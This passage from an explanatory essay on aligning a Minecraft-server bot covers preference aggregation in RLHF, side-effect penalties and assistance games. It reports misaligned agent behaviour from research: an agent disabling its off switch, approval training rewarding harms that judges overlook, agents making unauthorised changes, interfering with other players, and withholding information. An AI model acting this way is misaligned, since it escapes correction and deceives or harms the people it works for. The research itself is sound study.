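A fair objection to the chest calculation is that real people are inconsistent, especially about things they barely care about. If each player chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, the six who mildly favour borrowing pick it only 73% of the time, while the four owners pick it less than 1% of the time. Borrowing then wins about 44% of the comparisons, and the reward model correctly learns to score it lower. The comparisons partly capture how strongly players feel, because those with stronger preferences choose more consistently.

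The strength of a player's preference affects the comparison results only up to a point, because nobody can reject an option more than 100% of the time. If borrowing is worth +1 to each of eight players and −5 to each of the two owners, it wins 59% of comparisons although the total is −2. If the owners would be upset enough to make it −50 each, the total falls to −92 and borrowing still wins 58%.

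*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this problem by *distortion*, the best achievable average benefit to users divided by the average benefit that the trained policy delivers, in the worst case. Distortion depends on a number $\beta$ that describes how sharply people's choices follow their preferences, and the chest example corresponds to $\beta = 5$. At that level, if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best achievable average. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that people prefer at least half the time when it is compared with any other, reaches this limit. Standard RLHF can do far worse. When designers keep the trained policy close to the one it started from, as they usually do, its distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$, and it is unbounded for some ways of choosing the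 pairs to compare.

These are worst cases, and real disagreements may be milder. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) found that pooled RLHF has the same average effect on people as picking a random judge for each decision and doing what that judge would choose. This applies to systems that answer with some randomness, as chatbots do. In the chest example, such a bot would borrow 60% of the time, while a bot that always takes the highest reward would borrow every time. Picking a random judge works worst when a majority has a weak preference and a minority has a strong opposing one. Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for this pattern in people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, and generally didn't find it.

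This problem seems more likely to arise on a server. In most of those datasets, people judged what should happen to others, whereas players on a server have their own chests and houses. Whenever the bot could use a player's property to make deliveries slightly faster, the owner has much more at stake than everyone who would enjoy the faster deliveries.

Designers can protect the owners by recording who gave each answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose maximising total benefit subject to a minimum for each person, which gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. In the chest example, a rule that nobody may end up worse off than if the bot left the chests alone would forbid borrowing. In their data on chatbot answers from 2,387 people, setting a minimum removed the worst outcomes but lowered the average, and most of that drop came from protecting a few people. On a server,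 a minimum could let a single player who hates bots veto nearly everything.

The rule also needs a measure of how strongly people feel, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a judge who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 while two others give it 6. By saying 0, the judge lowers the average from 5 to 4, closer to the 3 they wanted. The median stays at 6 whatever score the judge gives, but it also doesn't reflect how strongly the judge feels. One advantage of the random judge is that nobody gains by lying.

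Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a more cautious approach that needs no names. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each option instead of a single score, and the agent avoids options whose lowest predicted scores are bad. On the jailbreak test, this cut the preference for harmful answers from 25.1% to 13.4%, with little loss in judging helpfulness. This approach can't recover the missing −5, but it can show that people disagree about chests. The bot could then ask the owner, which is far less trouble than guessing wrong.

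Conitzer and colleagues discuss how to select a representative jury from everyone a system affects. A small server has an advantage here over a chatbot with millions of users, because with ten players the jury can be the whole population. The designers can collect each player's ranking, combine the rankings by a rule that everyone knows, and change the rule if people dislike the results.

### A million sets of rules

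The bot's next server may have different customs. Suppose servers can differ on twenty yes-or-no questions, such as whether players may borrow from unlocked chests, cut trees near a house or ambush one another. There are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible sets of answers, which is too many to collect human comparisons for each one.

Pooling comparisons across servers has the same flaw as pooling them across players. If borrowing is fine on 60% of servers and forbidden on the rest, a reward model that isn't given the server for each clip will again score borrowing 0.41 higher. The bot will then take from chests on the 40% of servers that forbid it. Giving the reward model each server's customs as input would fix this. If the customs are mostly independent, the training data wouldn't need to include every combination, because the model could learn about chests on one server and ambushes on another.

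The other players' behavior is harder to cover. They may lock their chests after the first theft, retaliate, or start leaving out spare wood for the bot, and comparisons collected before the bot arrived contain none of these reactions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied which recordings a learner needs when each player has their own preferences. Their goal was to find a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of policies in which no player could do better by changing only their own policy.

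With a single agent, the recordings only need to cover the best policy. Zhang and colleagues proved that with several players, recordings of the equilibrium alone aren't sufficient to find it. If nobody in the recordings ever robs a chest, the learner has no data on whether robbing one would benefit a player. Recordings are sufficient if they also show each player departing from the equilibrium while the others stick to it. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) relies on a similar condition, because covering every combination of policies is rarely practical. If the eleven players on our server had five policies each, there would be about 49 million combinations, but only 45 in which at most one player departs from the equilibrium.

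Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with simulated preferences in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. With 960 recordings of expert pairs, the trained agents scored about 3. Replacing a quarter of the recordings with random play raised the score to 35. A mixture that also included experts paired with a weaker partner raised it to 222, and an even more varied mixture raised it to 239. The experts' games were all so good that the reward model couldn't learn what made them good. Variety mattered less in a chasing game that demanded precise movement, where more expert play was better.

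Designers should therefore include clips of thefts, clumsy partners and angry neighbours, as well as clips of players who behave well. But even perfect coverage wouldn't guarantee a pleasant server. A server where everybody steals can also be a Nash equilibrium, because a player who stops stealing while the others continue only ends up poorer.

The best reply to the problem of a million possible rule sets is that the bot can learn a server's rules after it arrives. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one set from the million. If most servers belonged to one of sixteen familiar types, four well-chosen questions could identify the type. Human feedback would then teach the bot how to find out what people mind, and the bot would learn the details on each server. The clinic experiment is a small example of this, since a few sentences of instruction changed how the agents treated other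 people's bookings without any retraining. But the bot has to know what to ask, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, probably wouldn't have thought to ask about the windows.

### Whether feedback spoils the test

Yonatan Cale, who used the tree house story to argue for alignment tests in Minecraft, proposed testing an AI that had received no feedback on Minecraft. He would take an AI already trained elsewhere with RLHF or some other alignment method, put it on a server with people, and see whether the game was still fun. A person playing for the first time knows not to chop down a friend's house, and Cale wanted to know whether the AI would carry over its understanding of people in the same way.

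He would still have trained the AI to play, but only on goals that a program can check, such as filling a chest with gold, killing the dragon or gathering 100 villagers in one place. He wanted to leave out even judgments about whether a waterfall is pretty. If people had already corrected the AI for bad behaviour in Minecraft, good behaviour there would show only that it had learned from the corrections. He suggested that an AI might need a thousand examples of what people like and dislike to behave well in similar situations, and still do something strange when it moved from the forest to the desert.

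Shah disagreed. People need some way to communicate to an AI what they want, and he didn't think the systems of the time were good enough to work it out without some training specific to Minecraft. He also found it hard to separate skill from alignment as neatly as Cale did. If learning to build what people want counts only as skill, it is unclear what work on building an aligned system would look like.

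Shah wanted to build a helpful agent, and anyone with that aim should use all the feedback they can get. Cale, however, wanted to learn whether an alignment method works in situations its designers didn't prepare for, and feedback on those situations would spoil the measurement. Language models have since weakened Shah's practical objection, because they can now follow plain-language orders in the game. A compromise is to give feedback about some customs and test the agent on others. Cale liked the idea of measuring and reporting how far an agent's good behaviour extended beyond its training.

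Cale's own objection to his proposal was that language models have already been trained on a lot of text about Minecraft, probably including how to behave on a server. A model that spares the tree house may be repeating advice from a forum. Another participant answered that the test would still be useful because a model that behaves badly in a familiar game will probably do worse in an unfamiliar setting, which would make failures more informative than successes.

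Others pointed out that the models know Minecraft is a game. Friends sometimes enjoy being mean to each other in games, so a prank on a server doesn't show that a model would behave badly at work. Cale replied that he was testing an assistant, and he doubted that a company would advertise its assistant by showing what a jerk it could be. His reply seems right for a bot that somebody has asked to fetch wood. It is less convincing on a server where ambushes are part of the fun, because a bot that refuses to fight there may be misjudging what the other players want.

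### More servers and smarter agents

"RLHF doesn't scale" can mean that it won't cover thousands of servers with different customs, or that it won't control an AI far more capable than the people judging it. The commenter who proposed the ban challenge expected RLHF-like methods to fail at controlling such an AI. Most of the problems with rule sets and pooled votes concern the differences in customs between servers.

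A more capable agent should cope better with many servers, because it can read the rules, notice that players on a particular server never enter each other's houses, and ask a sensible question when it isn't sure. Recording who gave each answer, or setting a minimum for each player, doesn't become harder as the agent improves. If preference training fails here, it will probably be because the designers pooled feedback they should have kept separate, or never asked the people who lost something.

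Judges miss more as agents become more capable. Cale wanted his test to use an AI vastly better than people at Minecraft, with too many thoughts for anyone to follow. It might control a thousand players at once, or plan in a simulator and build machines that no human player understands. A judge comparing two clips of such a machine may not know which one will lead to a flood on the neighbour's farm next week. Feedback given after the consequences still helps with visible damage such as floods, but not with damage that nobody traces back to the agent or that comes too late to undo.

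The skill that helps an agent treat other players well also helps it predict how people will judge it. An agent that can infer from a few remarks what a stranger would mind can probably also infer what the stranger would fail to notice. Training on approval rewards it for using both abilities, and players would seem equally content whether the agent avoided harming them or harmed them in ways they didn't notice.

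## Penalising side effects when other players also change the world

Human judges can overlook an agent's theft from another player's chest, and training on their approval then rewards the theft. Since 2018, researchers have tried adding a penalty to the reward for changing the world more than the task requires, whether or not anybody notices the change. These methods did well in small test worlds where the agent caused most of the changes, but they are much harder to apply when other players also change the world.

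### Subtracting a penalty for change

Designers can't list everything an agent should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, described a general form for the penalty instead. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the state of the world after the agent's action, and $\beta$ sets how much the penalty matters. Designers have to make two choices. The *baseline* $s'_{t+1}$ is an imagined state to set against the real one, usually the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The *deviation measure* $d$ turns the difference between the two into a number.

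A penalty on irreversible changes can still let an agent make the ones its task requires, while a flat ban would be simpler but would rule them out. For example, the reward for making an omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs, but the few seconds an agent saves by walking through a vase can't outweigh the penalty for breaking it. Similarly, the bot that has to fetch 64 logs can cut down trees in the distant forest if the reward for the logs outweighs the penalty.

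### What the agent can still reach

An obvious deviation measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. If $\gamma_r$ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0.

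The simplest penalty is $1 - R(s; s')$, but it hits its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. An agent that has broken one vase then has no reason to spare the next hundred. *Relative reachability* fixes this by looking at every state the world could be in:

$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \max\left(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\right).$$

This is how much harder states are to reach, on average, than they would be from the baseline. States that are easier to reach don't count.

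Krakovna and colleagues compared the two measures in a small grid where a box blocks the agent's path. Pushing the box down into a corner is quickest, and pushing it to the right takes slightly longer. Neither move lets the agent restore the starting position exactly, so the simple measure gave both moves the maximum penalty and the agent took the quicker route. With relative reachability, the agent pushed the box to the right, because a box in a corner can no longer be moved. But the exact calculation covers every pair of states, which is feasible for a small grid but not for Minecraft.

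### What the agent can still achieve

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the list of states with a list of goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), gives the agent $n$ auxiliary goals that it doesn't have to pursue. For each goal $i$, the agent learns $Q_i(s,a)$, the reward it could collect on that goal if it took action $a$ now and then pursued the goal as well as possible. Doing nothing is the action $\varnothing$. In the version from Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, the agent's reward is

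$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|.$$

The penalty is the absolute difference between the value of acting and the value of doing nothing, averaged over the auxiliary goals. The weight $\lambda$ plays the same role as $\beta$.

Because the penalty uses the absolute difference, it also applies when the agent improves its own prospects. If the agent is about to be switched off, for example, disabling the switch would help it with nearly every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would allow this. In the 2019 tests, an agent penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while an agent with the full AUP penalty left it alone.

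For the log errand, treat each way of getting the wood as a single action, and suppose for now that the neighbour's chest is locked. Dismantling the tree house earns 61 points and walking to the forest earns 51. The designers have chosen four auxiliary goals, and the bot has learned these values:

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Dismantle the tree house | Chop trees in the forest |
|---|---|---|---|
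| Spend the night in the tree house | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Look out from a high platform | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Reach the nearest village | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Hide in the forest | 40 | 40 | 36 |
| **Average absolute difference** | 0 | 30 | 1 |

The two errands are equally good when $61 - 30\lambda = 51 - \lambda$, which gives $\lambda = 10/29 \approx 0.34$. With a smaller weight the bot tears down the tree house, and with a larger one it walks to the forest. If $\lambda$ is above 51, it stays at home, because the penalty for even a few missing trees is more than the logs are worth.

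The tree house survives here because two of the goals depend on it. If none did, no weight would protect it. At least in tiny worlds, though, a few random goals can be enough to prevent a side effect. Turner and colleagues found that five were enough in one of their grids. Damage tends to get in the way of many goals at once, so a random handful will usually include one that it affects.

### SafeLife and later work

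*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced the first large test of these ideas, SafeLife, which is based on Conway's Game of Life. In that game, cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. The agent earns points for creating some patterns and removing others. Fragile green patterns that earn nothing are often in its way. The side-effect score compares where the green cells are at the end with where they would have been if the agent had done nothing. Designers may not use this score in training.

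Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried AUP there with a single auxiliary goal, which they produced by training a network to compress the game screen into one number. The table compares their agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, fewer green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
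| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Create patterns near sources of random new cells | 39% | 111% |

This was a strong result in 2020, since nobody had told the agent what to avoid. The main tests used levels the agents had trained on, but on the easiest task the penalty also helped when every level was new. The team was surprised that four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one. When they set the penalty weight too high, the agent stopped moving.

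*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a successor to AUP that makes the weight $\lambda$ easier to choose by adjusting it while the agent runs. The method accepts any scoring function in place of the $Q_i$ and comes with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. On a server, the weight could rise after complaints, but somebody would still have to notice the damage and report it.

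*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly measured side effects in language-model agents without training against them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of 11 leading models on 201 simulated office tasks. The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Ambiguous requests were the riskiest, but unambiguous tasks with a built-in trap still led to unauthorised changes in 8.4% of runs. *ClashBench* (2026) is closer to the situation on a game server, because it checks whether an agent finished its job by interfering with other useful work on the same machine.

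Current agents are far more capable than the ones in SafeLife, so these results suggest that skill alone doesn't remove the problem. Penalising mistakes may not be enough to teach considerate behaviour either. *Small agents should know what their tools do* reports that none of its trained agents learned to ask which contact the user meant when this was unclear.

### When somebody else moves the blocks

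The simplest baseline for a side-effect penalty is the state of the world when the agent starts. On a multiplayer server, this penalises the agent for everyone's changes. If a neighbour knocks down their own shed, the agent loses points, and it can avoid the loss by stopping the neighbour.

Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference* and demonstrated it with a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer, who eats it. The agent only has to walk to a goal square, and it can get there just as fast without touching the dish. Agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt when the baseline was the starting state, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change.

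Other agents with this baseline behaved just as badly. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that immediately broke a moving toy train to keep it in the same place. In SafeLife, a similar penalty gave agents an incentive to destroy the sources of new cells before those sources could change anything.

A better baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. But this baseline leads to *offsetting*. Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, where it would otherwise have been destroyed. Under several of the penalties, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase breaks in the world where the agent does nothing.

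This baseline can also reward interference when people respond to what the agent does. Suppose the user takes the 64 logs and starts building a cabin on a flower meadow. If the bot had never delivered the logs, the meadow would still be there. The penalty therefore counts the cabin as damage done by the bot, and the bot can lower its penalty by obstructing the user or taking the logs back.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli used a *stepwise* baseline partly to allow for such responses. It compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment. Once the user has the logs, the cabin will be built if the bot does nothing, so the bot has no reason to prevent it. To catch delayed damage, the bot can also simulate what would follow from each action. It may then be penalised for the cabin when it hands over the logs, but only once.

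The stepwise baseline fails when the agent should undo its own side effects. Suppose the bot has to open a neighbour's sheep pen to get through. When it opens the gate, it is penalised for the sheep's predicted escape. After that, the sheep will escape if the bot does nothing, so closing the gate doesn't reduce its penalty. Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. If a self-driving car does nothing on a winding road, it crashes and any coffee in the car spills anyway, so the penalty for spilling the coffee is zero.

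### Keeping future tasks possible

One reason to avoid side effects is that someone may later want the agent to do something else in the same world. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) therefore gave the agent a bonus for staying able to complete possible future tasks, each of which was to reach a particular state. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer put flowers in it, so it loses part of the bonus.

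On its own, the bonus leads straight back to the sushi problem, because a future task might involve the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues therefore added an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start. A future task pays only if both agents can complete it. In a world without chance, if the real agent needs $n$ steps and the reference agent needs $n'$, the task is worth

$$\gamma^{\max(n,\, n')}.$$

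If the customer has eaten the sushi in the reference agent's world, $n'$ is infinite for any task that needs the sushi. Such a task is worth nothing, so the agent has no reason to save the sushi.

In the sushi restaurant, only the agent without the reference interfered, and it did so in every episode. Both agents avoided all side effects in a puzzle with two boxes, where an agent rewarded only for keeping its actions reversible caused two side effects. Estimating the bonus with a neural network was less reliable. An agent using this estimate with the reference interfered 0.05 times per episode, and in a puzzle with three boxes it caused about one side effect instead of three.

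The reference agent starts at the beginning because Krakovna and colleagues wanted agents to close the gate behind them, but this means offsetting can return. Closing the gate and putting the rescued vase back on the belt both undo something the agent did. A do-nothing baseline that runs from the start can encourage both actions, while a stepwise baseline encourages neither.

Krakovna and colleagues proved only for worlds without chance that their method never rewards interference, and people are less predictable than that. Suppose a neighbour is equally likely to keep an old shed or knock it down, and the simulated neighbour in the reference agent's world decides independently. If the bot leaves the neighbour alone, the shed survives in both worlds a quarter of the time. If the bot blocks the neighbour, the shed survives in both worlds half the time. Any future task that needs the shed is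 then worth twice as much on average, so the bonus rewards the bot for blocking the neighbour.

A server's log of who broke each block lets the designers leave out of the penalty any changes that another player made directly. But they can't use it to decide who is to blame when the bot opens a gate, a sheep wanders out and a third player kills it. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) describes a method that estimates each agent's share of the blame when the total damage exceeds a tolerance, then gives each agent its own penalty. The method assumes that the designers can train all the agents. On the server they can train only the bot, although an estimate of its share would still be useful.

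### A theft that can be undone

Now suppose the neighbour's chest is unlocked and holds 128 logs. Taking 64 of them earns the bot 63 points. None of the four auxiliary goals involves the chest. If the designers add a fifth goal of collecting another 64 logs, the raid doesn't affect the bot's ability to achieve it, because 64 logs remain. The AUP penalty is zero, so the bot robs the chest at every value of $\lambda$.

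If a goal needed 100 logs, the penalty would reflect the theft, but perhaps only slightly, because the bot could refill the chest from the forest. These penalties are small by design when the agent can quickly undo what it did. Relative reachability without discounting ($\gamma_r = 1$) gives no penalty for a reversible change.

The future-tasks method and AUP protect the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes. This often protects other people too, since a demolished house is of no use to anyone. It fails when the bot and a neighbour have different uses for something, or when the neighbour minds having it taken more than being without it. For example, a neighbour who comes home to finish a roof and finds half the wood gone won't care that the bot could have replaced it. More training won't fix this, because the penalty measures the effect on the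 bot's options instead of the neighbour's.

### Counting other players' prospects

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, put other people's prospects into the reward directly. In their basic version, the agent finishes its task and then others act in the world it leaves behind. When the agent's last action leads to the final state $s'$, it receives

$$\alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma \, \alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\, V(s').$$

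Here $r_1$ is the agent's own reward, $V(s')$ is one estimate of how well others can do from state $s'$, and $P(V)$ is the probability that the estimate is right. The *caring coefficients* $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much the agent's own reward and other people's prospects count, respectively. Before the last step, the agent receives only $\alpha_1 r_1$.

They tested this in a simple grid inspired by Minecraft. Players gather wood and a hammer to make a box in a factory, which has only one key. In one experiment, two players worked at the same time, so the agent received a share of the other player's reward as it went along. The rewards below are all negative because players lose a point for every step, and the other player loses a further 100 if it can't finish.

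| Weight on the other player | What the agent does | Agent's reward | Other player's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other player go first | −33 | −25 |

The agent loses one point by returning the key and spares the other player a loss of 90, so even a tiny weight on the other player's reward is enough to make returning it worthwhile. If the agent lets the other player go first, it loses eight points and spares the other player a loss of eight, which is worthwhile only if it values the other player's reward above its own. Many courtesies on a server are like returning the key, in that the agent gives up little and spares others much more. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have used the door instead of smashing the windows and lost very little.

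The same approach handles the chest. Suppose the chest's owner loses 20 points in the raid and the tree house's owner loses 100 if it is dismantled. The forest trip is 12 points worse for the bot than the raid and 10 points worse than dismantling the tree house. The forest trip becomes the best choice once the weight on the owners exceeds $12/20 = 0.6$. Whether the bot could put the logs back now matters only to the extent that it matters to the owner.

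These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, and getting real ones is the main difficulty. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues didn't try to solve it, but they suggest that designers could learn what others value by watching the world, running simulations or asking many people. They also warn that different people's rewards may not be on the same scale. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) offers a shortcut in which the agent imagines swapping places with the other player and applies some of its own rewards. A bot that likes logs would correctly guess that the neighbour wants to keep the ones in the chest, but it might also wrongly conclude that the owner of the tree house would like it turned into logs.

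The designers must also decide how to combine several people's prospects. In a test where players shared a doll, an agent that used the average left the doll close to most of them. When it used the worst-off player's prospects, it shortened the longest walk any player had to make to the doll. When only losses counted, it left the doll where it had found it, because moving it would have left one player worse off.

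An agent can also give one player's interests so much weight that it harms others. In another test, a player had a garden on the shortest path to the exit and hated people walking through it. When the agent gave that player a small weight, it walked around the garden. With a weight of 10, it spent 50 points building a fence, which also forced a third player to take the longer route.

With any weighted sum, the bot will also do the damage if the reward is large enough. For example, it will dismantle the tree house if a user's request is urgent enough to make delivery within five minutes worth 1,000 extra points. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* limits harm first and lets the agent pursue its task only within that limit. It contrasts this with a method by Saisubramanian and colleagues, which puts the task first and reduces side effects only as far as it can without exceeding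 an allowed loss in performance. If the allowed loss were five points, the bot would still dismantle the tree house, because walking to the forest would lose it ten. Putting harm first avoids this but carries the same risk of vetoes as guaranteeing each player a minimum.

### Reading preferences from the world

Before BASALT, Shah and colleagues worked on a way to learn what people care about without asking them. When a robot arrives in a room where people have been living, the room already shows some of their preferences. If a fragile vase stands intact in the middle of the floor, the people there have probably been walking around it.

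The method considers the possible histories that could have led to the state $s_0$ that the robot finds. Let $\theta$ describe what the people value, and let $\tau$ be a possible history of their actions. The method looks for the values that make the observed state most likely:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \, \ln \sum_{\tau} p(\tau, s_0 \mid \theta).$$

The robot then adds these inferred values to the reward for its own task. In Shah and colleagues' tests, it avoided breaking the vase and the toy train without trying to keep the train still. It also learned that some changes are welcome. From a running train and a missing battery, it inferred that people wanted the train to run, so it put in a new battery when needed. An agent trained with the relative reachability penalty was penalised for using a battery, so it let the train stop unless the task reward included keeping the train running.

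This method could probably save the tree house. Logs don't form walls and a floor by chance, so somebody must have wanted them there. The building's survival is further evidence. Suppose players who needed wood have passed it 20 times. If nobody minded, and there was a 10% chance each time that the player would chop it up, it would have survived with probability $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. If everybody knew that the owner cared, it would almost certainly have survived. Finding it intact therefore multiplies the odds of the second explanation relative to the first by about eight.

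A robot can't infer that people value something from its survival if nobody goes near it. In one test, the vase stood far from any path the person would have taken, so the robot learned nothing about it and broke it. When the robot was unsure where the person had started, it considered more possible histories and spared the vase. The fact that someone built a tree house would still be evidence that people wanted it, even in a remote valley, but an untouched grove next to somebody's home would lack this evidence. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen, which people want in the atmosphere although they didn't put it there.

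Other players make the history harder to interpret. A crater left by griefers could look like something the residents wanted, and an abandoned shelter can look like a beloved tree house. The contents of the chest suggest that its owner wants logs in it, but they don't show whether a neighbour may borrow five. Shah and colleagues assumed a single person with one set of values, and suggested that future work model several people with different goals.

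The original method also needed hand-written descriptions of what matters in the world and complete knowledge of how the world works. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced both with trained networks and got simulated robots to reproduce a skill from a single snapshot of it. A current language model can probably recognise a tree house from a picture without simulating the past, but this doesn't help a bot that fetches wood without seeing where it comes from.

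## Helping one player without harming another

Side-effect penalties limit what a bot does while pursuing its goal, but the bot still has to work out what the goal is. A player who asks for logs may not mention which wood they want or what it is for. An agent that doesn't fully know what a person wants can infer the goal from what they do, or it can give them more options without guessing the goal. Both methods have done well in tests with one person, but both can go wrong when a second person is in the way.

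### A reward that only the user knows

In an *assistance game*, a person and an agent act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. Suppose a player lays a rectangle of stone on the grass. The agent should infer that the player is probably starting a house and might begin digging the foundation. The idea dates from 2014 and is often called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in the literature.

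Formally, this is a Markov game with two players and one shared reward. The parameter $\theta$ represents what the person wants, and both players receive $r_\theta(s, a)$ at each step. The person's policy can depend on $\theta$, while the agent's can depend only on what the agent has seen so far. The players work together to maximise the long-run value of this reward.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that assistance games remove an incentive to deceive that RLHF creates. An agent trained on approval gains from a theft that the judge overlooks. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the user really wants, so an agent whose user would hate the theft gains nothing by hiding it. Designers can base the reward on the user's goals only because they train the agent with simulated users and choose those goals themselves. Nobody can write down a real player's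 goals.

The agent also has a reason to ask questions. Suppose a user asks for 64 logs, and the agent estimates a 70% chance that they want oak and a 30% chance that they want birch. The right wood is worth 50 points and the wrong wood is worth 0. Fetching oak immediately is worth 35 points on average. If the annoyance of being asked subtracts 2 points, asking first is worth 48. If the agent were already 98% sure the user wanted oak, fetching it immediately would be worth 49, so it should do that without asking.

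*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gave language-model agents a similar calculation. The agent lists what the user might mean, simulates the answers to possible questions, and asks only if the expected improvement justifies the question. On a household planning benchmark, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences while asking about a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask them, which satisfied 44%. Agents often need this help with ambiguous requests. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026), the models tested recovered the user's intended task from such requests only 22–32% of the time, compared with 48% for people.

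But in these calculations a question is worth only what it adds to the user's reward. If the user doesn't care about the neighbour's tree house, the bot gains nothing by asking the neighbour about it.

### Misreading the user

An assistance game also needs a model of how people act. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives a small example of how a model that is too simple can fail. A person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. If the person wants shape A, the next block must go at the side. If they want shape B, they need one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot assumes that people choose their moves as if they were building alone.

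Suppose the person wants A, but the robot starts with only a 25% belief in A. The person puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted B would have done the same half the time, so the robot's belief in A rises to just

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5} = 0.4.$$

The robot still assigns B a higher probability than A, so it completes B by putting the last block on top. If the person had put their block on top instead, the robot would have completed B by adding one at the side. Whenever the robot initially assigns B a probability above two-thirds, the person has no move that leads to A.

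The robot does better if it assumes that people also choose moves to communicate their goal. Someone who wanted B could have made that obvious by building upwards, so the robot can treat a block at the side as evidence for A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that this reasoning identifies the goal in a single step for one class of games. The robot may find a message in the moves of a player who wasn't trying to send one, but the researchers argue that it will still respond more to what the person does than the simpler robot would.

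Even an assistant that shares the user's goal may have reason to withhold information. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, proved that an ideal assistant may sometimes hide things when neither side can see the whole world. Suppose a user is choosing between two carpets of different colours, and one is much cheaper. Their choice reveals little about which colour they like, because the price may decide it. If the assistant hides the prices, it learns which colour they prefer and can furnish the rest of the house to match. This incentive disappears if the user can tell the assistant what they like. The assistant can also have an incentive to hide information when people make more mistakes with full information than with less. In both cases it withholds information for the user's benefit, but many users would still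 object.

### AssistanceZero

Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a Minecraft game with more than $10^{400}$. A user and an assistant build a house together in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 spaces, with unlimited blocks. Only the user can see the design, which appears as a transparent overlay. The pair gains a point for each correct placement or removal by either of them and loses a point for each mistake. The designs come from houses that people built in Minecraft, and the tests used designs that were not used in training.

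Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a *model-free* algorithm, which adjusts the policy directly from rewards without learning to predict what will happen. With standard PPO, the assistant contributed nothing. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. After several changes, its share of the house rose to 7.2%. One change rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might learn to keep the user from building so that it can place the blocks instead.

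Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by using a neural network to guide a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can search because it has the rules and can check who has won. An assistant isn't given the design or the user's next actions, so AssistanceZero's network learns to predict both. For every space in the grid, it estimates the probability of each type of block. The search uses these predictions to simulate what might follow each possible action by the assistant, and the network then learns to choose the actions the search favoured.

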